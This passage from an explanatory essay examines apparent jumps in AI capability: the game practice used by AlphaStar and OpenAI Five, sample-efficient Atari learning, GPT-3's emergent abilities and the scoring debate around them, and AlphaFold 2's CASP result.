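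Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the replays mattered in a simplified setting with one map and one race. With no human data, the program had an Elo rating of 149, below the easiest opponent built into the game (418). Imitation alone scored 936, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 1,540. Adding the exploiters raised this to 1,824, so human data made a much larger difference than the design of the league. These runs were only about a tenth as long as full training, and the program without human data might have caught up somewhat with more practice. DeepMind doubted it, writing in its October *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) that a system has "almost no chance" of finding good strategies in StarCraft without prior knowledge.

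The replays were also a small part of AlphaStar's training. At about ten minutes each, the 971,000 games add up to 18 years of play, far less than the agents' own practice.

### Machine practice and human practice

OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it beat OG. Each agent in the final AlphaStar played an estimated 1,100 years or so of StarCraft II in 44 days of training. DeepMind published no total, so this estimate is based on training speed. Each agent learned from about 50,000 decisions a second and used each decision twice, so about 25,000 a second were new, with 0.37 seconds of game time between decisions.

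OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman assumed that a human needs at least 12,000 hours to become a professional, according to BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk*. PCGamesInsider.biz gives his upper figure as 20,000. *The structure of performance and training in esports* cites an average of 5.28 hours of practice a day for 115 elite players, while *Sleep Characteristics and Mood of Professional Esports Athletes* recorded 13.4 hours in a Korean team. A deliberately generous estimate of lifetime practice is 13 hours every day for ten years, or 47,450 hours. Professional careers typically last only three to five years, according to *Daily physical activity, coffee and energy drink consumption, and sleep patterns*.

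A year has 8,766 hours, so 45,000 years is 394 million hours. Dividing that by the two human totals gives the first row of the table.

| Program | Game time | Multiple of 12,000 hours | Multiple of 47,450 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 33,000 | 8,300 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019, one agent | Up to 200 years | 150 | 37 |
| AlphaStar, final, one agent | About 1,100 years | 800 | 200 |
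| AlphaStar, final, all twelve agents | About 13,000 years | 9,500 | 2,400 |

The last row is arguably the fairer one for AlphaStar, because each agent improved by playing the others. Counting OpenAI Five's five heroes separately would multiply its total by five.

These ratios are good evidence that the 2019 methods needed far more practice than people do, but poor evidence of how much better people are at learning, because people start with useful knowledge and skills. A new player can already see, use a mouse, read the rules and guess that a shrinking health bar is bad, whereas OpenAI Five had to discover that walking towards the enemy was worth doing. People also learn from other people's practice. The Dota 2 commentator Blitz told OpenAI that he had played for eight years before a professional team told him about one important tactic, which OpenAI Five found by itself.

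The ratios also depend on choices that the developers made to save time.

### Batch size, old data and Rerun

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five by having many machines play games while others used batches of the resulting experience to adjust the network. Berner and colleagues tested a batch eight times larger, which took about eight times the hardware and eight times the practice per adjustment. The program reached a given skill level about 2.5 times sooner, so it used about 3.2 times as much practice (8 / 2.5) to get there. OpenAI accepted this because it cut training from an estimated five months to two. The test covered only early training, and the benefit of large batches seemed to grow as the program improved.

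Learning was very sensitive to the quality of experience. It slowed markedly when the games came from a version of the network about eight updates old, a delay of a few minutes. Using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could stop the program from ever playing competently. Berner and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered even more than compute. They ran these tests at an eighth of the scale of their later run, mostly with one run per setting. The reuse result also helps explain the 45,000 years, because the method learned very little from each game and so needed an enormous number of them.

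During the original ten months of training, OpenAI changed the network, its inputs or the version of the game about twenty times, each time adapting the trained program instead of starting again. The most informative test came after the match, when OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), compared with 770 for the original. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

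Rerun played for about 7,400 years, a sixth of the original total, by an estimate from its training settings. It went through about 56,000 rounds of training, each with 32 batches of 983,040 game steps, and a step lasts 0.133 seconds. The version of OpenAI Five that lost to professionals in August 2018 had played about 10,000 years. Rerun became much stronger than that version with less practice, so the amount of practice cannot explain the difference.

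OpenAI attributed the improvement between August 2018 and April 2019 to eight times more training compute, which it got by training for longer. But the amount of practice had grown only 4.5 times. Days after the August defeat, OpenAI had also enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million, and a larger network needs more compute for every step of practice. Scale was still the main cause, if scale includes a bigger network as well as more games. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for planning over long periods, but an existing algorithm was enough.

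Rerun used that same algorithm, so its compute savings came from better settings and from not training on outdated versions of the game. Part of its winning margin may also come from having trained on the final version throughout, while the original had only about two weeks with it. OpenAI knew which settings to use only because of the first run. That run's compute should therefore count towards an estimate of what the first success required, but using it to estimate what a repeat would require would have given a figure about five times too high.

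### Learning from two hours of play

Other researchers instead tried to make programs learn as much as possible from a small, fixed amount of practice. Their standard test, Atari 100k, lets a program make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 old video games, or slightly under two hours of play per game. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which had a median score of 109% and beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. The previous best median was about 41%. Every program gets the same amount of practice on this test, so more experience cannot have caused the jump. DQN, an earlier program, had a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

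EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will unfold and then searches through its own predictions, much as AlphaGo Zero searched using the real rules. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

1. The program also learns to predict its own internal description of the next screen. The score gives it one number per step, often zero, while this description has hundreds, so each step teaches it much more.
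2. It predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the exact step when each reward will arrive. In the game Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.
3. It uses its current model to re-evaluate old experience, so games that an earlier, weaker version played remain useful. OpenAI Five had no such correction and had to throw old games away.

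*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. All of its runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes, not counting the time spent learning the task.

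Progress has continued unevenly. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median on Atari 100k to 129% of human level. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practising in the game. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI system while using a hundredth of the data. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) reported a method that averaged 1,205 points in the game Alien, where random play scores 185 and the human baseline is 7,128. That is 15% of the way from random play to the human score, so programs can still learn some games far more slowly than people even when the median is above 100%.

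Methods that need less practice have not generally needed less compute. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) timed three recent methods on a single Atari game, and they needed 17, 27 and 75 hours on a graphics card to learn from less than two hours of play. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) found that programs designed to need few frames take longer to reach a given score than one designed for speed. Dreamer 4 trained on 256 to 1,024 TPUs. In DreamerV3's tests, larger networks needed less practice, which suggests that part of the gain in sample efficiency comes from using more compute. There are exceptions, such as EfficientZero V2, which needs fewer search simulations than the original EfficientZero.

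### Two different forecasts

OpenAI Five supports Berner and colleagues' expectation that their method will work for any two-sided contest that can run as hundreds of thousands of simultaneous copies. The speed of each copy matters less than how much computing it needs. OpenAI ran its practice games at about half normal speed because that let it run slightly more than twice as many. The same approach is impractical without a simulator. A thousand physical machines running continuously would need 45 years to collect 45,000 years of experience, and more than seven years to match Rerun's total.

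EfficientZero and its successors give forecasters reason to expect that sample efficiency will bring some fields within reach where each trial is expensive, as in robotics or medicine. In such fields, 17 hours of computing would be well worth spending to need only two hours of trials. Most of the evidence still comes from games. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) trained goalkeepers for a commercial game, EA Sports FC 25, in under a day, more than 50% faster than with standard methods, but that was also in a simulator. Forecasters should therefore be much less confident about which fields will come within reach, or when.

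## GPT-3 and abilities that seemed to appear with size

Language models learn from text that people have already written, so they need no simulator. OpenAI trained both GPT-2, announced in February 2019, and GPT-3, from May 2020, only to predict the next token. Yet GPT-3 could do sums, answer trivia questions and pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples. OpenAI had changed little between the two models except their scale, so GPT-3 is the clearest case of a jump that came mainly from scale.

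### What changed from GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the earlier GPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which used GPT-2's design with one main change. In alternate layers of the network, each token could draw on only some of the earlier tokens, which saves computation.

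| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 117 |
| Main text collection | 40 GB | 570 GB | 14 |
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank | 35.8 | 20.5 | 0.57 |

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give no figure for GPT-2, but they trained a model of similar size to GPT-2 (1.3 billion parameters) on as many tokens as GPT-3. GPT-3 took 132 times as much compute as that model.

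OpenAI also chose the text more carefully. It trained a classifier to find web pages resembling trusted sources, removed near-duplicates and used the better sources more often. An enlarged version of GPT-2's training set held about 4% of the available tokens but supplied 22% of the training mix. Brown and colleagues didn't measure how much these steps helped. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Scores on the trivia test TriviaQA still rose with every increase in size, from 7% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest, so more text cannot explain the rise.

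Some of GPT-3's records were due in large part to a new way of testing. In "few-shot" testing, the prompt contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and the model's parameters stay fixed. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the previous record was 68%. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, so more than half of its lead came from the examples and the format. With the same format and examples, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-3 model's score fell from 43% to 22% with the examples, so the technique worked only above a certain model size.

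Other gains did not depend on the examples. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of questions about a document. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with them.

### Was GPT-3 ahead of trend?

GPT-3 was on trend for the compute used to train it. Its loss stayed very close to the power law that smaller models had followed, even though Brown and colleagues extended the curve to a hundred times more compute. It could be ahead of trend only for its release date, because OpenAI had increased its spending sooner than expected.

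The usual test for that comparison is Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. Brown and colleagues left out many other standard tests because GPT-3's training data contained them. Perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5 in 15 months, a gain of 0.56 nats, which is about twice GPT-2's gain over the previous record. In an online debate in 2021, a forecaster who had charted these records argued that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level one or two years later. By the AI Impacts method, that estimate implies an earlier rate of progress of 0.17 to 0.25 nats a year.

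GPT-3's lead in size was smaller. The largest ordinary language models had grown from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, about thirteenfold a year. GPT-3 was ten times larger than the biggest of these, which is less than a year's growth at that rate.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist and early advocate of scaling, replied that perplexity on Penn Treebank had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. Nobody had used the trend to predict that a model of about this size would learn tasks from examples in its prompt, and nobody could say at what perplexity the next ability would appear. Gwern suspected that the smooth overall curve was an average of hundreds of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and sudden rise. The trend's continuation was also informative, because GPT-3's critics had expected it to break.

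Yudkowsky sided with Gwern, and their opponents challenged him to name a measurable ability that would jump, so that they could bet on it. One opponent also pointed out that human ratings of a Google chatbot had risen steadily as its perplexity fell.

Both positions can be right because they concern different curves. The forecaster was describing how loss falls over time, and GPT-3 was modestly early on that curve. Gwern was asking how ability depends on loss, a curve that may be steep in some places and flat in others. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about half of two-digit addition and subtraction problems right, and fewer than 10% of three-digit ones. The full GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. Even an exact forecast of GPT-3's loss would have given no basis for predicting its three-digit addition score.

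### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

Memorisation is a poor explanation for GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like errors in calculation. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

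*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of cases. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, stayed at chance level up to about 10^22 FLOP of training compute and were well above it at 3 to 5 × 10^23. Some techniques also had a threshold. Asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers to maths problems only from about 10^23 FLOP.

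These thresholds are less exact than they look. The 13-billion-parameter model is treated as the start of three-digit arithmetic, but it still failed more than nine times in ten. On another arithmetic test, GPT-3 models improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models did so only at 10^23. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a nearly fourteenfold gap in compute, so steady improvement across that range would have looked like a sudden jump.

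### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In their model, the loss per step falls smoothly as the network grows. If this loss is L, the chance of getting a step right is e^(−L). With no partial credit, the chance of success on a ten-step answer is e^(−10L).

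In the invented figures below, the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per step | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Accuracy on a single step improves most between the two smallest models, but success on the whole task barely changes between them. The task score then rises sharply while single-step accuracy improves more slowly. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero 16% of the time. The calculation assumes mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is not true of real models.

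"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring rule could explain sudden jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong symbols instead of requiring an exact answer turned the sudden rise into a gradual one. With exact scoring but many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first.

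Wei and colleagues had considered this objection a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even while accuracy stayed flat, which is consistent with the objection. But they noted that partial credit does not explain why the intermediate steps improve, and that many emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute the multiple-choice jumps to a scoring rule that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct answer first. They rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

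This is good evidence against a sudden change inside the model in most of these cases, but the jump in usefulness can still be real. A bookkeeper can't use a total with only four of its five digits right, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for bookkeeping.

### Sharp changes that survive a change of metric

The best evidence for thresholds that are not caused by scoring comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores at equal pretraining loss. Models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters scored about the same when their losses matched, so size mattered because it lowered the loss, and a small model could match a larger one if it was trained long enough to reach the same loss.

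On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, and this continuous measure showed a threshold too.

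The Brier score result was less clear. The score improved faster below the threshold, but it had also been improving above it. Du and colleagues discount the earlier improvement because a Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. They did not try a continuous measure on GSM8K, so the evidence that holds up under a different metric covers only the two exams. Even there, scores rose gradually once they had started to move, so the evidence shows that progress began suddenly, not that the models suddenly became competent. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this text and this tokenizer.

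Some changes inside a network may also be abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in continuous internal measures of small models. Such discontinuities are weaker evidence about abilities, since an internal reorganisation need not make a model more useful.

### Why benchmark scores were hard to predict

A continuous metric can remove a jump without making the score predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this difficulty on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 0.5%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. The model answers correctly. A larger model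 might give the correct option 2% and the wrong one 3%, so it would get the question wrong even though it gives the correct option twice the probability.

The effect was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The raw log-probability of the correct answer was closely correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% once the researchers compared the probability with those of the listed alternatives. It did not recover with the Brier score and was even lower with accuracy. A forecast therefore has to cover how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, which the usual scaling laws leave out.

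*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that larger models do worse on some tasks, and that on others performance falls with scale before it recovers. Developers also train commercial models further after pretraining, which *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out can shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute.

### Predicting scores directly

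In December 2025 a team at Apple reported much better results under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Earlier methods had usually predicted the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, which adds the errors of two steps together. Krajewski and colleagues instead fitted the score directly:

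−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero; C is training compute; and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The ten-step example above follows the same kind of curve, because the negative logarithm of its success rate halves at each row, from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, without assuming anything about steps.

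They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. However, they fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. In the ten-step example, that rule would exclude the two smallest models, so a forecaster would have nothing to fit until the ability had begun to appear. The test also covers a smaller increase in compute than the one from the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the full model.

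van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that score near zero. They made the test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, or by blending its predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model, and varied the amount of help. Accuracy rose smoothly with help, and more help acted much like more compute. They could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to

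b₁ × (log of compute) + b₂ × (amount of help) + b₃

and then set the help to zero to predict the score of a larger model on the original test.

In one family of models, GSM8K scores stayed near zero up to 10^22 FLOP, but the model trained with 10^23 FLOP scored 25.9%. A curve fitted without hints to models of up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP barely improved the prediction. A curve that used hints came within 3 points of the actual score using only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the final compute, though it relied on a teacher that had the solution in its prompt.

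This is the strongest evidence so far that some apparently sudden abilities are predictable. The method still requires a test with known solutions, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. The main comparisons also leave out cases where every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that then does not appear.

### From smooth loss to a useful ability

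Forecasting a date requires deciding how reliable the system has to be, even when the curve is known perfectly. In the ten-step example, a model with about 340 billion parameters succeeds half the time. Reaching 90% takes a model about 520 times larger, because the loss per step has to fall from 0.069 to 0.011. A programmer who checks every result might accept the first model, while a company that wants to leave the system unattended would need the second, so they would forecast different dates from the same smooth curve. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's loss figures from 2026.

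Forecasters can also misread a lack of progress. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when its prompt contained one example. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suspected that the network design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without that change. GPT-3's failure therefore didn't prove that a new method was needed, although the previous tenfold increase in scale had not been enough.

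## AlphaFold 2: a large gain on a public dataset

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. In the talk *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, Jumper, who led DeepMind's work on the problem, says that measuring the shape takes a year or two and costs about $100,000. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as experiments can measure them. It learned from a public archive that its competitors also had, used a modest amount of training compute and, unlike AlphaGo Zero, had no simulator to practise in. It is therefore a useful check on explanations that attribute jumps to more data, compute or experience.

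### The CASP contest and its score

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers find proteins whose structures experimenters have just measured but not published. Competitors receive the amino-acid sequences and usually have three weeks to predict the structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

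The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains that assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with percentages of 70, 88, 96 and 98 would score 88. Random predictions score about 20. A score of 50 means the overall fold is roughly right, and a score above 90 means the fine details are right too. Because experiments also contain errors, even a perfect method is very unlikely to score 100.

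### The size of the jump

Predictions were already good for proteins with well-studied relatives, because a program could copy much of a relative's known shape. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) draws a trend line through the scores of the best predictions at each contest. For the easiest proteins, the line rose from about 90 in earlier contests to 95 in 2020. For the hardest, it rose from just above 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold was the most successful entrant, to about 85 in 2020. Other teams beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

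Earlier progress was too irregular to follow a single trend. One older measure is how accurately programs identify pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. Accuracy stayed at about 20% from 2000 to 2014, although sequence data grew enormously. It then rose to just under 50% in 2016 with better statistical methods, and to about 70% in 2018 with neural networks.

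An expert's forecast gives a clearer baseline. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi recalled that in 2018 he had expected a median score of about 80 by 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only after about ten years. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020, roughly eight years earlier than he had expected.

The AI Impacts method gives a smaller figure. Jumper puts AlphaFold 2 about 30 points above the first AlphaFold, which implies a 2018 median of around 62. Going from 62 to 80 in four years would be 4.5 points a year. At that rate, a 30-point gain would take nearly seven years. It took two, so the jump was about five years of progress. The two estimates differ because AlQuraishi expected the last details to take longer than the overall shape.

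Some of this gain would have happened without AlphaFold 2. The next best team in 2020 was already about as accurate as AlQuraishi had expected anyone to be in 2022, partly because DeepMind had described its 2018 methods well enough for others to reproduce them.

### The same data, modest compute and no simulator

Experimenters deposit the protein structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In his Nobel lecture, DeepMind's chief executive put its size at about 170,000 structures (Hassabis, 2024). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018. The model could use newer structures as templates when making predictions, but it was not trained on two years of deposits that its competitors were free to use. DeepMind also used the Big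 Fantastic Database, a new collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences, but this was public and several other teams used it.

Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. At a peak speed of roughly 6 × 10^13 operations a second per core, that is at most 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP, so GPT-3 took more than 40 times as much. This figure covers only one run. Jumper said that most of the compute in such a project goes on ideas that fail, and DeepMind had enough compute to try many of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought the other teams together probably had far more people and computing power, but that these were divided among competing groups. Compute may therefore have helped DeepMind find its method sooner, even though the method did not need an exceptional amount.

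Inference compute is a weak explanation too. AlphaFold 2 used between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days per protein in the contest. DeepMind later found that a version eight times faster was about as accurate. The faster version needed about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids.

The program also had no equivalent of self-play. The rules of Go determine the winner of any finished game, but there is no easy way to check a guessed protein structure, and simulating the physics is too slow even for moderately large proteins. AlphaFold 2 did learn partly from examples it had generated. DeepMind had an early version predict the structures of 355,993 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from this set. DeepMind selected these examples using only the model's own confidence, whereas in self-play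 the rules of the game determine the result. The procedure improved accuracy considerably, but the design could reach high accuracy without it.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The main clue to a protein's shape comes from related proteins in other species, which have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. When two amino acids touch, a change in one during evolution often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close. The first AlphaFold summarised these correlations for each pair of positions and used a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, to predict the distance between each pair. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

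AlphaFold 2 instead keeps the whole alignment of related sequences, a table with one row per sequence and one column per position. A second table holds what the network has inferred about each pair of positions. The network updates both tables 48 times using attention, an operation that learns which other entries are relevant to the one it is updating. Each table affects the updates to the other, so a new estimate about a pair can change how the network processes the alignment.

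Estimates about pairs of amino acids have to be consistent with a single three-dimensional shape. If A is 5 ångströms from C, and C is 6 from B, then A and B can be at most 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates its estimate for A and B using its estimates for the other two sides of such triangles.

Another module turns these estimates into atomic positions. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating piece, starts with every piece at the same point, and moves and rotates them over several rounds. The whole network runs four times, with its output fed back in after each of the first three passes. Training compares the final shape with the experimental one and adjusts every stage to reduce the difference, whereas the first AlphaFold's network learned only to predict intermediate quantities such as distances.

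### What each part contributed

DeepMind removed components one at a time and retrained the network, and no single idea explained the gain. Jumper said that removing a geometric technique that makes the network treat a rotated protein as the same protein lost only two or three points of the roughly 30-point improvement. Some outside researchers had credited that technique with the gain. Replacing the convolutional network with a standard transformer, the attention-based design used in GPT-3, made almost no difference by itself. *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024), the slides from his Nobel lecture, reports that an early hybrid of a new structure module and the first AlphaFold's distance predictions scored about two points below the original program.

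*Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold 2, interprets the published tests as showing many mechanisms whose contributions largely add up to the whole. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper has called AlphaFold 2 the opposite of the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more compute eventually beat designs built on human knowledge.

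The sequence databases could largely substitute for each other. Removing the Big Fantastic Database lowered the average score by 0.4 points, and removing MGnify, another large collection, lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Even if nobody had had any of these sequences in 2018, 6.1 points would be only about a fifth of the improvement.

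### Retraining with fewer structures

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) directly tested how many protein structures AlphaFold 2 needed for training. They rebuilt the model with open training code and matched its accuracy, then retrained it on much smaller sets of structures. They scored its predictions with lDDT-Cα, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurate the distances between nearby amino acids are.

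| Structures used for training | Protein chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, early in training | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Only 10% of fold types | About 6,400 | 0.68 |
| Only 5% of fold types | About 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mostly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mostly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

Cutting the number of structures by 92% barely lowered the score early in training, while restricting their variety lowered it much more. Training on 1,000 chains chosen at random worked better than training on 2,000 from a few fold types. The small samples are still not a substitute for the full archive, because full training raises the score to about 0.90 and the short runs did not learn some of the rarer details.

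The first AlphaFold had a median of 0.62 at the 2018 contest, slightly below the 0.64 that the new design reached with 1,000 chains. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the new design was 100 times more data-efficient, and Jumper has repeated the figure. The comparison is too rough to support an exact number. The two scores come from different proteins, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that contest targets are usually harder than other newly solved structures. The small runs also kept their full alignments of related sequences, which contain a good deal of structural information. The result for 10,000 chains doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is strong evidence that the jump is very unlikely to have come from a somewhat larger archive.

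The experiment also weakens the compute explanation. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the full training time.

### Was the database the real cause?

There is a good case for giving the archive most of the credit. Replacing its 170,000 structures at $100,000 each would cost $17 billion, far more than DeepMind plausibly spent on the project. Experimenters determined these structures over decades and shared them freely, and AlphaFold 2 would have had nothing to learn from without them. Once the archive existed, designing AlphaFold 2 might have been a fairly cheap last step that someone was bound to take.

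The archive could have been necessary for this result without causing the jump. To explain why accuracy rose so much between 2018 and 2020, or why DeepMind did so much better than its rivals, a cause has to differ between the two years or between the groups. The archive was available to everyone, and AlphaFold 2 trained on none of the structures added between the contests, but the method differed. A group led by David Baker reported similar accuracy within a year, after DeepMind had outlined its approach, which also suggests that the ideas had been the limiting factor.

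Data probably explains why proteins had a jump and RNA did not, though method explains why the protein jump came in 2020. RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA that also folds, but the archive held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote. At the 2024 contest, neural networks were no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures, and both did very badly when no related structure was known. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) suggest that the shortage of structures is the most likely reason, though RNA may also be harder to predict. Given the RNA results, we should not assume that 1,000 examples will be enough in other fields.

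Forecasters can use a large archive to see where a jump is possible, but it gives them little help in predicting when. For example, sequence data had grown for fourteen years with almost no progress in predicting contacts.

### After 2020

After AlphaFold 2, the best scores for single proteins rose only slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. The contest's organisers attribute this plateau to experimental error, which limits how closely a prediction can match a measured structure. The score therefore cannot show how much the methods are still improving on proteins they already predict well. Poor predictions have become rarer, and most of the remaining ones involve large proteins.

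Predictions for groups of proteins that bind together improved sharply in 2022, when competitors applied AlphaFold's methods to them. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2020 that this step would be easier than the original problem. Accuracy improved much less in 2024 and still appeared to be below the experimental limit. Antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult to predict, probably because the two molecules have no shared evolutionary history that would show up in the alignment.

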